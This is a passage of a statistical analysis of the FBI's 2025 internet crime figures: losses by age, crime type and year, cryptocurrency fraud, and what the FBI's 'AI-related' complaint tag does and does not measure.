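Cryptocurrency accounts for 72% of investment fraud, as ASIS International's *Half of 2025 U.S. Fraud Losses Were Linked to Cryptocurrency Scams* reports. This is consistent with the complaint data, in which 84% of investment complaints mention cryptocurrency.

The contrast makes sense because a company that pays its suppliers by bank transfer would be suspicious of an invoice payable in Bitcoin, while an investment fraud victim believes that cryptocurrency is the investment.

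Other frauds have no such dominant payment method. The most common one accounts for 43% of transactions in tech support fraud, 40% in government impersonation, 31% in romance fraud and 28% in extortion. These scammers seem to take whatever the victim can send. Cryptocurrency kiosks, machines that turn cash into cryptocurrency, are one option for people who have never used an exchange. Losses in complaints involving kiosks came to $389 million, and people over 60 reported $257 million of that. Complainants aged 17 or younger most often paid with gift and prepaid cards.

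### Losses by age

Older people lose more money, and the increase is steady from one age group to the next.

| Age | Complaints | Reported losses | Average loss, all crimes | Average loss, investment fraud |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 20 | 31,254 | $67 million | $2,100 | $18,900 |
| 20–29 | 112,069 | $563 million | $5,000 | $26,700 |
| 30–39 | 153,293 | $1.7 billion | $11,000 | $51,400 |
| 40–49 | 167,066 | $2.96 billion | $17,700 | $83,900 |
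| 50–59 | 124,820 | $3.7 billion | $30,000 | $136,900 |
| 60 and over | 201,266 | $7.75 billion | $38,500 | $207,900 |

The FBI gives the average of $38,500 for the oldest group, and the other averages are calculations from its tables.

Older people's higher losses don't seem to come mainly from falling for costlier kinds of fraud. Within investment fraud alone, people over 60 lost almost eight times as much per complaint as people in their twenties, as the last column shows. Investment fraud also makes up a smaller share of their complaints (8%) than of complaints from people in their fifties (10%).

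A simpler explanation is that older people have more wealth to lose. A 25-year-old who fully believes a scam may have only $20,000 to send, while a 65-year-old may have a pension fund and a house. The Department of Justice reports that some victims were cashing in retirement accounts or selling their homes when the FBI reached them.

People over 60 reported 63% of romance fraud losses and 70% of losses to fake lotteries, sweepstakes and inheritances. They reported only 19% of losses to business email compromise. People in their forties and people in their fifties each reported a larger share of those losses, probably because they are more likely to handle a company's payments. Extortion made up 42% of complaints from people under 20.

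The FBI's press release, as reprinted by HSToday, understates the rise in older people's losses. It states that Americans over 60 reported about $7.7 billion in losses, "up 37% from 2024", but the report shows that their losses rose 59% and their complaints rose 37%. The press release therefore implies that they lost about $5.7 billion in 2024, when they lost about $4.9 billion.

### Businesses and states

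The FBI doesn't say how much of the $20.9 billion businesses lost. As a rough guide, BEC, data breaches and ransomware, whose victims are mostly organizations, account for $3.5 billion, or 17% of losses. The true share could be somewhat lower or higher, because some BEC victims were home buyers and companies also lose money to other crimes. Individuals almost certainly lost most of the total.

Losses also vary by state, even after adjusting for population. Californians reported the most, at $3.7 billion, or $93 per resident. Losses per resident were $140 in the District of Columbia, $42 in Illinois and $23 in Louisiana. Alaska had the second-highest rate of complaints, after the District of Columbia, but ranked 19th for losses per resident. A few very large losses can affect a state's ranking, particularly if its population is small.

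### Losses above $100,000

The FBI counted 18,589 people with cryptocurrency-related complaints who lost more than $100,000, about one in ten of that group. It also counted 12,444 complainants over 60 with losses that large, about one in sixteen of that age group.

Adding the two together gives 31,033, but that counts some people twice. A retired teacher who lost $300,000 to a fake cryptocurrency platform would be in both groups. The overlap is probably large, because cryptocurrency cases make up more than half of the losses reported by people over 60. Other large losses are in neither group, as a $2 million BEC payment reported by a 45-year-old accountant would be. The FBI doesn't publish a figure for everyone who lost more than $100,000, but the total is at least 18,589.

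The report also doesn't give the total these people lost, but it can be roughly estimated. If the other 163,000 cryptocurrency complainants lost an average of $20,000 each, which is generous given that some lost nothing, their losses would come to about $3.3 billion. That would leave $8.1 billion for the 18,589 people who lost more than $100,000, an average of about $436,000 each. Fewer than 2% of all the complaints IC3 received in 2025 would then account for almost 40% of the year's losses.

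## How 2025 compares with earlier years

Reported losses set a record in 2025, as they had every year since 2019. They grew 26%, more slowly than in 2021, 2022 and 2024, but the number of complaints rose unusually sharply.

### The yearly totals

| Year | Complaints | Change | Reported losses | Change | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 49,711 | | $17.8 million | | $360 |
| 2005 | 231,493 | | $183 million | | $790 |
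| 2010 | 303,809 | | about $1 billion | | about $3,500 |
| 2015 | 288,012 | | about $1 billion | | about $3,500 |
| 2019 | 467,361 | | $3.5 billion | | $7,500 |
| 2020 | 791,790 | +69.4% | $4.2 billion | +20% | $5,300 |
| 2021 | 847,376 | +7.0% | $6.9 billion | +64% | $8,100 |
| 2022 | 800,944 | −5.5% | $10.3 billion | +49% | $12,900 |
| 2023 | 880,418 | +9.9% | $12.5 billion | +22% | $14,200 |
| 2024 | 859,532 | −2.4% | $16.6 billion | +33% | $19,372 |
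| 2025 | 1,008,597 | +17.3% | $20.877 billion | +26% | $20,699 |

The totals for 2001 to 2015 come from a chart in the FBI's 2025 report, and those for 2019 to 2023 from the FBI's *2023 Internet Crime Report*. The FBI published the last three growth rates for losses and the last two averages. The other rates and averages are calculations, mostly from rounded totals.

The FBI's *2020 Internet Crime Report* puts that year's losses above $4.1 billion in its introduction but at $4.2 billion in its statistics pages. If the true figure was closer to $4.1 billion, losses grew slightly more than 64% in 2021.

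Losses grew 26% in 2025, down from an average of about 41% a year from 2020 to 2024. In dollars, though, the 2025 increase of about $4.2 billion was the largest so far, slightly more than the increase in 2024.

CyberScoop correctly reports that losses have risen almost 400% since 2020. It also says they totaled more than $71.3 billion "in that five-year period", but that sum covers six years, 2020 through 2025.

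The published 26% increase in losses depends on rounding. Multiplying the average loss for 2024 by the number of complaints gives a total of about $16.65 billion, which the FBI printed as $16.6 billion. Losses in 2025 were 25.8% higher than the printed figure, which rounds to 26%, and 25.4% higher than $16.65 billion. The difference is trivial, but it explains why the calculations below come to 25.4%.

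### More complaints or larger losses?

Most of the growth in 2025 came from more complaints, as noted earlier. A simple formula shows how much:

losses = complaints × average loss

In 2025, complaints rose 17.3% and the average loss per complaint rose 6.9%, which together raised total losses by 25.4% (1.173 × 1.069 = 1.254). If the average had stayed at its 2024 level of $19,372, the extra complaints would have added $2.9 billion. The higher average added the other $1.3 billion.

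In 2024, complaints fell 2.4% and the average loss rose about 36%, so the higher average accounted for all of the growth in total losses. It is probably wrong to conclude that criminals took more from each victim in 2024 and reached more victims in 2025.

Complaints with no loss again cause the problem. Suppose ten people file complaints one year. One lost $100,000 and the other nine only received suspicious emails, so the average loss is $10,000. If five of those nine don't file the next year, the average doubles to $20,000, even though nobody lost more money.

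Something similar seems to have happened with complaints from the United Kingdom. IC3 received 216,633 in 2020 and 288,355 in 2023, a third of that year's total. The drop in 2025 described earlier followed an even larger one in 2024. The numbers before 2024 look odd because in 2023 the UK had about a fifth of the US population but more than half as many complaints as the US. Canada, the next country on the list, had 6,601.

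Many of the British complaints were probably about phishing. Phishing and spoofing complaints fell from 298,878 in 2023 to 193,407 in 2024, when UK complaints fell by about 186,000. Most of the 2023 phishing complaints probably gave no age. People over 60 filed 24% of that year's complaints that gave an age, but only 2,856 phishing complaints, or 1% of the phishing total.

A British organization may have been forwarding phishing reports in bulk, without the victims' ages, and later stopped. That would fit the figures, but this is a guess, and the FBI hasn't said so. Whatever the cause, the fall in phishing complaints is poor evidence that criminals sent fewer phishing messages.

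Complaints that name a US state or territory avoid most of this problem. The figures below are sums from the FBI's state tables.

| Year | Complaints naming a US state or territory | Reported losses | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 541,000 | $3.8 billion | $7,000 |
| 2023 | 517,000 | $10.9 billion | $21,100 |
| 2024 | 696,000 | $13.7 billion | $19,600 |
| 2025 | 920,000 | $18.9 billion | $20,600 |

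On this measure, complaints rose by about a third in both 2024 and 2025, while the average loss stayed near $20,000. The contrast between the two years largely disappears, because the growth in losses came from more complaints in both.

The average loss jumped earlier, tripling between 2020 and 2023 while the number of US complaints fell slightly. Much of that increase came from investment fraud, which grew from 8% of all losses to 37%. IC3 received 8,788 investment complaints in 2020, with an average loss of about $38,000, and 39,570 in 2023, with an average loss of about $115,000.

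The small dip in the average in 2024 may mean little. About $3 billion of that year's losses had no US state attached, compared with $1.6 billion in 2023 and $2 billion in 2025, so the state tables may have missed more American losses than usual. The FBI also counted 59,271 complaints in 2024 about toll scams, mostly text messages demanding payment of a fake road toll, with combined losses of $129,624, or about $2 each. Complaints like these can lower the average by adding to the count without noticeably changing the total lost.

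Even the US figures can't show whether more people became victims or more victims filed complaints.

### Which crimes added the $4.2 billion

The table breaks down the increase by crime type, for everyone and for people over 60. The changes are in billions of dollars and are calculated from the FBI's figures.

| Crime type | Losses, 2024 | Losses, 2025 | Change | Change among people over 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
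| Investment | 6.57 | 8.65 | +2.08 | +1.69 |
| Tech and customer support | 1.46 | 2.13 | +0.67 | +0.06 |
| Government impersonation | 0.41 | 0.80 | +0.39 | +0.21 |
| Business email compromise | 2.77 | 3.05 | +0.28 | +0.18 |
| Confidence and romance | 0.67 | 0.93 | +0.26 | +0.19 |
| Personal data breach | 1.45 | 1.31 | −0.14 | +0.07 |
| Non-payment and non-delivery | 0.79 | 0.50 | −0.28 | +0.05 |
| Everything else | 2.53 | 3.50 | +0.97 | +0.42 |
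| Total | 16.65 | 20.88 | +4.23 | +2.86 |

Investment fraud accounted for 49% of the increase in reported losses in 2025, about the same share as in 2024, and for half of the growth since 2020. The number of investment complaints rose 52% in 2025, but the average loss fell 14%, from about $137,000 to $118,500. Either scammers are reaching people with less money, or more people with smaller losses are reporting them.

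Government impersonation losses nearly doubled in 2025, almost entirely because complaints rose 87%. Business email compromise losses grew by only 10%. Their share of all reported losses fell from 44% in 2020, when business email compromise was by far the costliest crime, to 15% in 2025. They still rose 63% over those five years, but investment fraud losses grew much faster, from $336 million to $8.65 billion.

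People over 60 accounted for little of the growth in tech support fraud in 2025, despite its reputation as a crime against older people. Their losses rose only 6%. Among people under 60 who gave their age, losses rose from $137 million to $712 million and complaints rose 71%.

Some of that jump may come from account takeovers, in which scammers pose as a bank's support staff to get into a victim's account. The FBI counted about 4,700 complaints about these takeovers in 2025, with losses of $359.7 million, but it doesn't say which crime type they belong to.

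In non-payment and non-delivery fraud, sellers never get paid, or buyers never get their goods or get worse ones than they paid for. Losses fell by $282 million in 2025, but 2024 was probably the unusual year. Losses had jumped from $310 million in 2023 to $785 million in 2024, even though complaints fell slightly.

Complaints that gave no age accounted for about $543 million in 2024, most of that year's losses, and $96 million in 2025. Among complaints that gave an age, losses rose from $243 million to $407 million. A few very large losses in 2024, perhaps reported by companies, would explain this pattern. If so, ordinary shoppers and sellers lost more in 2025 even though the total fell.

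Smaller categories vary even more from year to year. Reported ransomware losses fell from $60 million in 2023 to $12 million in 2024, then rose to $32 million in 2025. The 2025 figure is 159% higher than the 2024 figure but 46% lower than the 2023 figure, so neither percentage is a reliable guide to the trend.

### Losses among people over 60

People over 60 reported losing $2.86 billion more in 2025 than in 2024, equal to 68% of the total increase. Their reported losses rose 59%, compared with 25% overall. Investment fraud contributed $1.69 billion of the $2.86 billion.

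However, more filers now answer the optional question about their age. The FBI's *2023 Elder Fraud Report* warns that only about half of that year's complaints included age data. The share, calculated from the FBI's age tables, was 63% in 2024 and 78% in 2025.

Suppose one 70-year-old lost $100,000 in 2024 and left the age question blank, and another lost $100,000 in 2025 and gave their age. Recorded losses among people over 60 would rise by $100,000, although older people lost the same amount in both years.

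The missing British complaints probably explain part of the drop in complaints with no age recorded, but they are unlikely to have involved much money. Losses with no age recorded also fell, from about $5.1 billion to $4.1 billion, while losses with a known age rose by about $5.2 billion. Some of the apparent increase in every age group could therefore come from better recording of ages.

A fairer comparison uses only losses for which the victim's age is known. Those losses rose 45% overall and 59% for people over 60, whose share grew from 42% to 46%. If older people had the same share of the losses where no age was given, their total losses would have risen by roughly 37%. This estimate is only an illustration, because businesses may be more likely than individuals to leave the age question blank. It still suggests that losses among older people grew faster than total losses, though by a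 smaller margin than the published figures imply.

People over 60 reported $966 million in losses in 2020 and $7.75 billion in 2025, eight times as much, while the number of complaints they filed doubled. This longer comparison needs the same caution, because only 59% of complaints in 2020 gave an age.

### Cryptocurrency grew more slowly than the total

Losses in complaints that mention cryptocurrency rose 22% in 2025, from $9.3 billion to $11.4 billion. Losses in all other complaints rose 30%, from about $7.3 billion to $9.5 billion, so cryptocurrency's share of the total fell from 56% to 54%.

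The pattern was the reverse in 2024, when cryptocurrency losses rose by about two-thirds and other losses rose only about 6%. Cryptocurrency accounted for most of the growth in losses that year, but slightly less than half in 2025.

The change is clearest within investment fraud. Investment losses in complaints that don't mention cryptocurrency rose 82%, from $751 million to $1.37 billion, and the number of such complaints rose 80%. These complaints remain a small part of investment fraud, but they accounted for $620 million of the $2.08 billion increase in investment fraud losses.

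Investment clubs may be part of the reason. In these scams, criminals draw people into online groups and recommend stocks or other investments. The FBI counted about 1,600 complaints about them in 2025, with losses of $160 million. It published no matching figures for 2024, so their contribution to the growth is unknown.

### Changes in what the FBI counts

IC3's grand totals are easier to compare over time than its categories. It listed 33 crime types in 2020 and 26 in 2025. Since 2020, it has stopped listing gambling, terrorism, civil disputes and reshipping as separate types and has added SIM swaps and botnets. Charity fraud, the one type it added in 2025, was also listed in 2020, with almost the same number of complaints.

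The FBI also seems to have changed how it assigns losses to crime types. The losses it listed for each type in 2020 add up to about $5.05 billion, 20% more than that year's total of $4.2 billion, so the FBI must have counted some losses under more than one type. IC3's current rule of one type per complaint prevents this. Growth rates for individual crime types since 2020 are therefore approximate, but double counting could not plausibly explain a 25-fold rise in investment fraud.

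The broader groupings of crime types can change even between consecutive reports. The FBI counted 263,455 complaints about "cyber threats" in 2024, with losses of $1.57 billion. The five crime types in the same chapter of the 2025 report add up to 10,153 complaints and $0.52 billion. Because the groupings differ, the 96% drop in complaints doesn't show that attacks on computers fell by that much.

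The FBI changed the list of crimes in this group in 2025. The 2024 figure is exactly the sum of phishing, personal data breaches, ransomware, malware, botnets and SIM swaps. For 2025, the FBI dropped phishing and personal data breaches and added breaches of organizations' data. If the 2024 list is used for both years, complaints rose by less than 1% and losses by about 3%.

The total for cyber-enabled fraud has a smaller problem of the same kind. The FBI's published complaint counts rose 36%, from 333,981 in 2024 to 452,868 in 2025. But the 2025 count includes identity theft, while the 2024 count matches the sum of the other fraud types alone. Including identity theft in both years, complaints rose 27% and losses rose 28%.

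IC3 has also combined phishing with spoofing (faking a sender's address or phone number), which it once counted separately. The FBI's report for 2023 gives two figures for phishing complaints in 2022, 300,497 in a chart and 321,136 in a table. The chart appears to compare phishing alone in 2022 with phishing and spoofing together in 2023, so it shows almost no change. The table uses the combined category for both years and shows a 7% fall.

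The FBI's 2023 total probably measures the same thing as its totals for other years, although the wording differs. The introduction to the 2023 report refers to "potential losses" of more than $12.5 billion, which could suggest that the total included failed thefts. But the FBI also calls the same figure "losses", and the losses it lists by crime type, which it describes as adjusted, add up to $12.35 billion.

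The 2020 tables list "victims" where later ones list "complaints". The FBI used both words for the same 241,342 phishing reports in 2020, so it doesn't seem to have changed what it counted.

### Inflation and population

Reported losses in 2025 were five times the 2020 total in nominal terms and four times as large after inflation. US consumer prices rose by about a quarter between those years, so the $4.2 billion reported in 2020 was worth about $5.2 billion in 2025 dollars. Adjusting for inflation of around 3% in 2025 reduces that year's rise in losses from 25% to about 22%.

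Population growth makes even less difference, since the US population grew about 3% in those five years. In 2025 dollars, the losses reported in the state tables rose from about $14 per resident in 2020 to $55 in 2025.

Comparisons with 2001 are much weaker. IC3 was then a year old, and few people could have known about it. Americans also did far less of their banking, shopping and investing online, and cryptocurrency didn't exist. The $17.8 million in losses reported that year would be about $32 million in 2025 dollars. Annual complaints have multiplied by 20 since then, and losses by about 650 after inflation. Those increases reflect the growth of the internet and IC3 as well as crime, and the FBI's data are not enough to separate the three.

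## What the AI-related figure counts

IC3 tagged 22,364 complaints from 2025 as "AI related", with losses of $893,346,472. That is 2.2% of the year's complaints and 4.3% of its losses. The average is about $40,000 per complaint, roughly twice the average for all complaints. (The shares and the average are calculations from the FBI's totals.)

The FBI tags a complaint as AI-related if the information reported "contains a reference to artificial intelligence (AI)." Nobody has to establish that a criminal used AI or that AI was connected to the loss. As with the cryptocurrency tag, the FBI counts the complaint's whole loss, even if the victim only remarked that a promotional video looked computer-generated.

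### Tool, bait or passing mention

Most readers will assume that criminals in these cases used AI as a tool, for example to clone a voice or write messages. The title of the FBI's chapter, "Artificial Intelligence (AI) Used in Cybercrime", encourages that reading.

But scammers can also advertise AI in a fraud that doesn't require it. For example, they may promise that an AI trading program will make investors rich, when the program does nothing or doesn't exist.

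Regulators were warning about this well before IC3 began counting. In a joint alert, the federal securities regulator, an association of state and provincial regulators, and the body that oversees US brokers described an increase in investment frauds involving the "purported use" of AI (SEC, NASAA and FINRA, 2024). The North Dakota Securities Department (2024) gave an example of the sales pitch: "Our proprietary AI trading system can't lose!" It added that the people making such claims are running investment schemes that exploit AI's popularity.

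Some of these schemes are very large. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates derivatives markets, describes one in its customer advisory *AI Won't Turn Trading Bots into Money Machines*. Cornelius Johannes Steynberg, a South African, stole more than $1.7 billion in bitcoin from at least 23,000 people through a business called Mirror Trading International. Customers could join with $100 in bitcoin and supposedly needed no trading experience. Over about three years, the scheme took almost twice as much as all the AI-related losses IC3 recorded for 2025.

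More recent cases are smaller. In December 2025, the SEC (2025) sued three supposed cryptocurrency platforms and four investment clubs, alleging that they defrauded retail investors of more than $14 million. Two of the clubs were called AI Wealth Inc. and AI Investment Education Foundation Ltd. The clubs recruited members on WhatsApp by promising profits from AI-generated trading signals, and their leaders sent members to the fake platforms, according to Bloomberg Law's *Fake Crypto Platforms, WhatsApp Clubs Bilked Investors, SEC Says* (2025). In May 2026, the SEC (2026) charged Nathan Fuller, of Texas, alleging that he raised about $12.3 million from some 150 investors, partly by claiming that he would trade cryptocurrency with his own AI bots.

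It isn't known how many of these investors filed complaints with IC3. Any complaint that repeated the sales pitch met the definition of AI-related. A scam can also use AI both as a selling point and as a tool, as when a club advertises its AI signals with a deepfake (an AI-made imitation) of a famous investor.

In other complaints, the victim only mentions or suspects AI. Ruth, the invented victim from earlier, thinks her supposed boyfriend's photos came from an image generator. She may be right, but scammers also steal photos of real people, and she can't easily tell the difference. A complaint could also refer to AI even if the scammers never used it, for example if a man asks a chatbot whether an investment site is genuine and pastes its answer into his complaint. An analyst might decide not to tag that complaint, but the definition would allow the tag.

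The FBI doesn't say how many complaints fall into each group. Its chapter describes AI only as a tool and doesn't mention fake AI products.

### AI complaints by crime type

The counts and losses in the table come from the FBI, except for the last row, which is the remainder after adding up all 26 crime types. The shares are calculations.

| Crime type | AI-related complaints | AI-related losses | Share of all complaints of that type | Share of all losses of that type |
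|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | 4,356 | $632.0 million | 6.0% | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise | 135 | $30.3 million | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| Tech and customer support | 574 | $19.5 million | 1.2% | 0.9% |
| Confidence and romance | 626 | $19.0 million | 2.7% | 2.0% |
| Personal data breach | 1,204 | $18.8 million | 1.8% | 1.4% |
| Employment | 691 | $12.6 million | 2.8% | 3.5% |
| Phishing and spoofing | 803 | $10.3 million | 0.4% | 4.8% |
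| Non-payment and non-delivery | 609 | $3.7 million | 1.1% | 0.7% |
| Extortion | 1,764 | $2.9 million | 2.0% | 2.4% |
| No crime type listed | 8,868 | $94.8 million | 3.7% | 16% |

Investment fraud accounts for 71% of AI-related losses but 19% of AI-related complaints, which is the main reason the average AI-related loss is so high. Outside investment fraud, AI-related complaints average about $14,500, not much more than the $13,000 for complaints that don't mention AI. The gap is wider within investment fraud, where complaints average $145,000 if they are AI-related and $117,000 if they don't mention AI.

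According to the FBI, investment scammers use AI to quickly generate thousands of conversations, each of which looks different to the person receiving it. Investment clubs also use AI-generated videos and voices of celebrities and chief executives as endorsements. Generating conversations would especially suit cryptocurrency investment fraud, because the scammer has to chat with each target for weeks. But investment fraud is also where the promise of AI is most effective at attracting victims, so this category, the largest part of the $893 million, is the hardest to interpret.

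The FBI says scammers engaged in business email compromise (BEC) use chat generators to write emails that mimic a company's chief executive, and cloned voices to request wire transfers. It puts losses to BEC scams "involving AI" at over $30 million. That total comes from only 135 complaints, about one in 180 of all BEC complaints, so a few large thefts could make up much of it. Cloned voices may also be overrepresented, because the executive will say afterwards that they never made the call, which points to AI. A bookkeeper who receives a well-written fake invoice has no similar clue that AI wrote it.

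Romance scammers use AI to create fake profiles and script messages, and victims reported losing over $19 million in cases that the FBI describes as having a "likely AI-nexus". Under the same heading, the FBI discusses distress scams, in which a caller uses a cloned voice to pose as someone in trouble. In the older version, the caller poses as a grandchild, and in newer ones, as another relative or a close friend. Victims reported losing over $5 million to distress scams. The FBI doesn't make clear whether this figure covers all distress scams or only those with suspected voice cloning. The difference matters because scammers posed as grandchildren over the phone long before they could clone voices. Even if AI played a part in every case, $5 million would be less than 1% of AI-related losses.

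Job seekers probably lost most of the almost $13 million in the employment figure, not companies that interviewed an impostor. The FBI's definition of employment fraud covers people who believe they have a legitimate job and lose money, or launder it, while doing that job. Beside the figure, however, the FBI describes applicants who disguise their voices, possibly with deepfakes, during online interviews. These applicants generally want to get into an employer's computer network, and the FBI sees no significant dollar losses from this.

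Extortion is the second most common crime type among AI-related complaints, but the FBI's chapter has no paragraph on it. The chapter links to a December 2025 warning about criminals who alter photos or videos to make a fake kidnapping look real. Sextortion could be another source, since criminals can threaten people with AI-generated sexual images instead of real ones. Extortion and harassment together make up 11% of AI-related complaints and 0.5% of the losses.

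A few smaller categories show how broad the tag is. The 63 AI-related complaints about copyright and counterfeiting involved $10.1 million in reported losses, 38% of all losses of that type. The FBI gives no details about these complaints. A novelist who accused an AI company of copying her books and claimed a large loss would fit both the crime type and the tag, but few people would call that an AI scam.

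The AI-related figure includes few complaints about hacking. Ransomware, malware, botnets, SIM swaps and breaches of organizations' data together account for 144 AI-related complaints and $6.3 million in losses. None of the 16 ransomware complaints included a reported loss. A hospital hit by ransomware usually can't tell whether the attackers wrote their code with an AI model.

### What victims can't see

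The same problem affects fraud, because a victim who never suspects AI won't mention it, and the FBI says synthetic content is becoming harder to detect.

Newsroom America's *FBI Jacksonville Warns Holiday Shoppers as Scams Cost $503 Million Nationwide* (2026) reports that on November 30, 2026, the FBI's Jacksonville office warned that criminals were using "super intelligence" technologies to imitate the websites of retailers and delivery services with "incredible accuracy". The $503 million in the title is the 2025 total for non-payment and non-delivery fraud, and less than 1% of it came from complaints that mention AI. Either few of those scammers used AI or few shoppers noticed. A shopper who pays a fake store has almost no way of knowing how the site was built.

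SecureWorld's *FBI: AI-Enabled Fraud Topped $893M in 2025* (2026) calls the figure "a floor, not a ceiling" because of such omissions. This would be right if every dollar in the total came from AI-assisted crime. But the total can also include losses from scams that used AI only as bait and from complaints that mentioned it only in passing, so the true figure could in principle be lower. If $300 million of the $893 million involved no AI tools, and other victims lost $200 million to AI-assisted scams without realizing AI was involved, the true figure would be $793 million. If the unnoticed losses were $2 billion instead, it would be about $2.6 billion.

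The second case seems much more likely, because chatbots are cheap and most online scams depend on written messages. But the FBI has published no estimate of either error, so this is a judgment about how scammers work that IC3's data can't confirm.

Investment losses with a reported link to AI were $632 million, while all investment losses exceeded $8 billion. The FBI says this demonstrates that "many victims do not realize the extent AI may be involved in scams". It doesn't, because the gap would look the same if most investment scammers didn't use AI.

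Other accounts leave out the uncertainty about the figure. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* describes the $632 million as "confirmed to be AI-assisted fraud", but the FBI wrote only of a "reported AI-nexus". The FBI's own press release, reprinted by HSToday, describes AI itself as accounting for the 22,364 complaints and "costing Americans" the money lost. By November 2026, the US Treasury was citing the number in holiday advice to shoppers as a measure of losses from "AI-driven fraud", according to *Treasury Warns of Holiday Scams as AI Fraud Losses Top $893 Million* (Stone, 2026).

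### Missing crime types and two cryptocurrency counts

The 26 crime types in the FBI's AI table add up to 13,496 complaints and $799 million. The other 8,868 complaints, 40% of the total, have no listed type. The cryptocurrency table is inconsistent with the FBI's rule on descriptors in the same way, but the gap there is only about 10%.

IC3 may have identified AI-related complaints by searching for terms like "AI" and "deepfake", though the FBI hasn't explained how it applies the tag. A search of all complaints would explain the missing types, because it would tag many that analysts had never classified. It would also fit a definition that requires only a reference to AI. If IC3 did use a search, the count probably includes many passing mentions.

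The AI chapter of the FBI's report lists 7,623 complaints that mention both AI and cryptocurrency, with losses of $659 million, but the cryptocurrency chapter lists 8,712, with losses of $742 million.

The missing crime types could account for this too. The AI chapter's table may cover only complaints with a crime type, while the cryptocurrency chapter may count all complaints tagged with both descriptors. If so, the difference of 1,089 complaints and $83 million would come from the 8,868 complaints without a type. Those have losses of $95 million, enough to cover the difference. The other 7,779 would average about $1,500 each, which is plausible for complaints that nobody classified. But the FBI may instead have produced the two tables on different days.

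Complaints that mention cryptocurrency account for 74% to 83% of AI-related losses, depending on the count, compared with 54% of all losses reported to IC3. The share is higher largely because investment fraud makes up so much of the AI-related losses, and most investment fraud involves cryptocurrency. Most of the $893 million is therefore also part of the cryptocurrency total.

### Older and younger victims

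People over 60 filed 3,143 AI-related complaints and reported losses of $352 million, an average of about $112,000 per complaint. They account for 39% of AI-related losses, slightly more than their 37% share of losses from all internet crime in the report.

Older people were less likely than others to mention AI, however. The tag appears on 1.6% of their complaints, compared with 2.4% of the rest and 2.7% of those from people aged 17 or younger. Younger people may be better at recognizing AI, or quicker to suspect it. They also report different crimes, which may explain some of the gap. The 355 AI-related complaints from minors involved $126,391 in total, and extortion is the most common crime in minors' complaints overall. The FBI doesn't break down AI-related complaints by age and crime type together, so its figures can't show how much each explanation contributes.

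### The count for the first seven months

In a holiday statement in December 2025, the FBI said AI accounted for more than 9,000 complaints across all types of scams in the first seven months of the year. The full-year count of 22,364 leaves about 13,000 for the last five months, which would mean the monthly average roughly doubled, from about 1,300 to about 2,700.

Criminals may have used AI more in the second half of the year, or victims may have become more likely to mention it. IC3 may also have tagged older complaints as AI-related later. If analysts reviewed the spring's complaints again in early 2026, or ran a keyword search on them, some of the apparent increase after July would come from complaints filed in the first seven months.

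The two counts may cover different kinds of complaint. The FBI's holiday statement gives IC3's total for 2024 as 535,314 complaints and $13.7 billion, well below the 859,532 complaints and $16.6 billion in that year's annual report. The statement was about scams, so its totals may exclude other crimes. If the AI count of 9,000 has the same exclusions, it is too low to compare with the full-year count of 22,364. Scaling it up by the ratio between the two 2024 complaint totals gives about 14,500 AI-related complaints in seven months, slightly more than seven-twelfths of the full-year count. On that assumption, AI-related complaints did not accelerate.

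The FBI has no count of AI-related complaints for 2024. In its three-year tables for people over 60, it marks the AI tag as "not captured" in 2023 and 2024. The number wouldn't have been zero, since the FBI was already warning in December 2024 that criminals were using generative AI in financial fraud. But nobody can calculate how much AI-related complaints grew in 2025, and the first annual comparison will have to wait for IC3's 2026 figures.

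## How much of the growth AI explains

Reported losses rose by $4.2 billion in 2025, and nobody has measured how much of that increase AI caused. Losses in complaints that mention AI could account for at most about a fifth of it. AI's true share could be higher, because victims often can't tell whether a scammer used AI, or lower, because some victims would have lost the same money without it.

### What the FBI has said

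In its December 2025 holiday statement, the FBI described fraud as "accelerated by artificial intelligence", which implies that fraud would have grown more slowly without AI. The statement's only AI figure was more than 9,000 complaints in seven months, with no earlier period for comparison.

The FBI is more careful in the annual report. It writes that AI can create convincing profiles and personalized conversations, "often in mass quantities", and that many victims don't realize how far AI may be involved. These claims are about what AI makes possible, and the examples come under the heading "How AI Could Be Used in Frauds/Scams". The FBI also notes that people have manipulated video and audio for decades, and it doesn't assign AI any share of the growth in losses.

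In its press release, reprinted by HSToday, the FBI ranks AI-related complaints "among the costliest". That is fair, since their $893 million in losses would rank sixth if AI were a crime type, just behind romance fraud. But this total doesn't show what made overall losses rise.

Keith Custer, a supervisory special agent in the FBI's Baltimore office, came closer to explaining the cause of the growth in *You're on a hit list*, a local television report by WMAR. Custer said that losses had doubled from $10 billion to $20 billion in three years and that "some of that may be new reporting". Custer attributed the rest to organized criminal groups that now use AI. That could mean AI drove the growth, or that these groups were growing anyway and also adopted AI.

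Custer also described emails their father had received about supposed credit card charges. The emails included the last four digits of his card and links to the card company's real website, and Custer needed a minute to find the false phone number. AI may have helped write them, but a person could have written them without it.

Action News Jax, a Florida television station, reported an FBI warning that AI was "fueling a surge in holiday fraud". The accompanying figure of $1.6 million lost in North Florida cities from November 2024 through January 2025 covers only one holiday season, so it can't show whether losses rose.

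### What the AI tag can show

If no complaint mentioned AI in 2024, all $893 million in AI-related losses in 2025 would be new and would account for 21% of the $4.23 billion rise in total losses. Without them, the 2025 total would still have been 20% higher than the 2024 total.

The table applies the same assumption to five crime types. The changes and shares are calculations from the FBI's figures.

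| Crime type | Rise in losses, 2024 to 2025 | AI-related losses, 2025 | Largest share of the rise the tag could cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | $2,078 million | $632 million | 30% |
| Business email compromise | $276 million | $30 million | 11% |
| Confidence and romance | $257 million | $19 million | 7% |
| Tech and customer support | $670 million | $19 million | 3% |
| Government impersonation | $392 million | $7 million | 2% |
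| All complaints | $4,226 million | $893 million | 21% |

Reported losses to government impersonation nearly doubled, yet hardly any of the victims mentioned AI. Outside investment fraud, complaints tagged as involving AI could account for at most 12% of the rise in losses.

The assumption also overstates AI's share of the growth, because scammers were already using AI in 2024. If IC3 had tagged complaints that year and found $450 million in AI-related losses, those losses would have risen by about $443 million in 2025, or a tenth of the total increase.

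Tagged losses therefore account for at most 21% of the growth, but the share AI caused could be higher or lower. Scams go untagged when the victim doesn't notice AI, and tagged losses can include money the victim would have lost anyway. In Ruth's invented case, even if an image generator did make the photos, stolen ones would probably have cost her the same $80,000, yet the full amount would be tagged. Suppose another scammer spoke no English and used a chatbot to translate every message. He couldn't have run the scam without it, but his victim would have no reason to mention AI, so none of the loss would be tagged.

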